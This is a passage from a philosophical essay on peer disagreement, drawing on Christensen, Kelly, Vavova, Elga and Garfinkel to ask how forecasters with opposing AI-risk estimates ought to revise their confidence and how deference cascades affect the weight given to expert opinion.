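Justin (2025) replies in *More Hope for Conciliationism* that idealised cases are still a useful starting point for messier ones. He counts two people as peers if they are equally well placed to form accurate beliefs about the question, which doesn't obviously require identical evidence. The onlooker wants to know roughly whether the camps are peers in this sense.

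King doesn't think people can dismiss disagreement just because peers are scarce. He suggests that it is irrational to keep a belief someone else rejects unless you have some reason to think you are more likely to be right, so being unable to tell whether your evidence or judgement is better than your opponent's is already a problem. Someone sure of the 20% estimate, or of the 0.12% one, would then need a reason to trust their own camp more, and the lack of proof that the camps are equal wouldn't be enough.

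#### What should each camp do?

Christensen compares two rules for responding to disagreement. Under the first, you must move towards the other person's view unless you have independent reason to think you are the better judge. Under the second, you must move only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think they are as good a judge as you.

He prefers the second rule because of cases like that of a man in a foil hat who has seen Elvis in a waffle and insists that nearly everyone is deluded. This man disputes almost everything you believe, which leaves you hardly any undisputed evidence that you are the better judge. The first rule would therefore make you doubt nearly all your beliefs. Under the second, his disagreement gives you little reason for doubt, because you have no good reason to think his judgment is as good as yours.

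King's principle is close to Christensen's first rule. If it is correct, the camps' failure to find a difference in competence already gives both a reason to lower their confidence. Under the second rule, that reason depends on positive evidence that the camps are equally competent. There is some such evidence, since they share many beliefs, have similar credentials, and both include good short-range forecasters. It is much stronger than the evidence anyone has of being equal to the man in the foil hat, but much weaker than the evidence the two diners have about each other's arithmetic. A conciliationist who follows Christensen should therefore expect both camps to lower their confidence noticeably, but not necessarily to adopt the midpoint between their views.

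Steadfast philosophers would resist compromise even if someone proved that the camps were peers. Kelly imagines two peers with the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in some claim, but one answers 20% and the other 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that both should have to move equally far, since one of them reasoned well. Christensen replies that the person who answered 80% has an additional reason to move, because he misread the original evidence. This doesn't help either AI camp much in practice, because each believes that it has read the evidence correctly.

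Vavova (2013), in *Confidence, Evidence, and Disagreement*, argues that disagreement matters less when the evidence is hard to evaluate. She has in mind factors that already justify low confidence. Her argument seems to apply to AI risk, where people should expect informed opponents. If the evidence is that hard to evaluate, neither camp should have been very sure of its estimate before hearing from the other.

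Whichever rule is right, neither camp can treat the disagreement itself as a growing record of the other's mistakes. Justin repeats Elga's argument about two copy-editors who count the errors in a long series of articles and often get different totals. Suppose you were one of them, and were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed. You would end up almost certain that you were the better copy-editor even though nobody had checked any of the articles, which Elga calls absurd.

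### Why discount a person but not a camp?

Markers are more useful for judging individuals than camps, because individuals differ much more than camp averages do. The nine Great Lakes specialists' scores, for example, ranged from excellent to hopeless. A large group's average hides most of this variation, and both AI camps surely contain good and bad judges.

One of Christensen's examples shows how you can discount an individual without begging the question. Suppose that 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of yes-or-no facts, and the other 1%, from a careless publisher, are right about only 1%. You know that yours is a good one. If a stranger's almanac contradicts it once, the chance that hers is a bad one is only 20%. That chance rises to 86% after a second contradiction and 99% after a third.

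Someone who disagrees with well-established answers on many unrelated subjects is probably a poor judge, and you can say so without taking a view on AI risk. This is much harder to say about a whole side of the dispute, because hundreds of people, many with ordinary records elsewhere, would all have to be unreliable. The XPT also found almost no relationship between participants' accuracy and their estimates of AI risk, which makes it less likely that either side consists of poor judges.

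In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that people shouldn't infer too much from the fact that Yudkowsky, specifically, expects disaster, but he also noted that many other experts are very concerned. If the onlooker accepts everything in the review, she should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty less weight and the other experts' estimates about as much weight as before.

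"Deference cascades", in which people adopt a view from someone who adopted it from someone else, are an important exception. Garfinkel worried that some people's alarm came from them. Suppose ten people put the risk at 20%, but eight of them copied a ninth. The onlooker has only two independent opinions, and only one left to weigh if the ninth person turns out to be a poor judge.

The same could happen on the sceptical side, if many engineers dismiss the risk mainly because LeCun does. Surveys could ask respondents whose judgement they relied on and whether they had formed a view before hearing that person's. Without such data, when a prominent person loses credibility, the onlooker can't tell how much less she should trust the people who agree with them.
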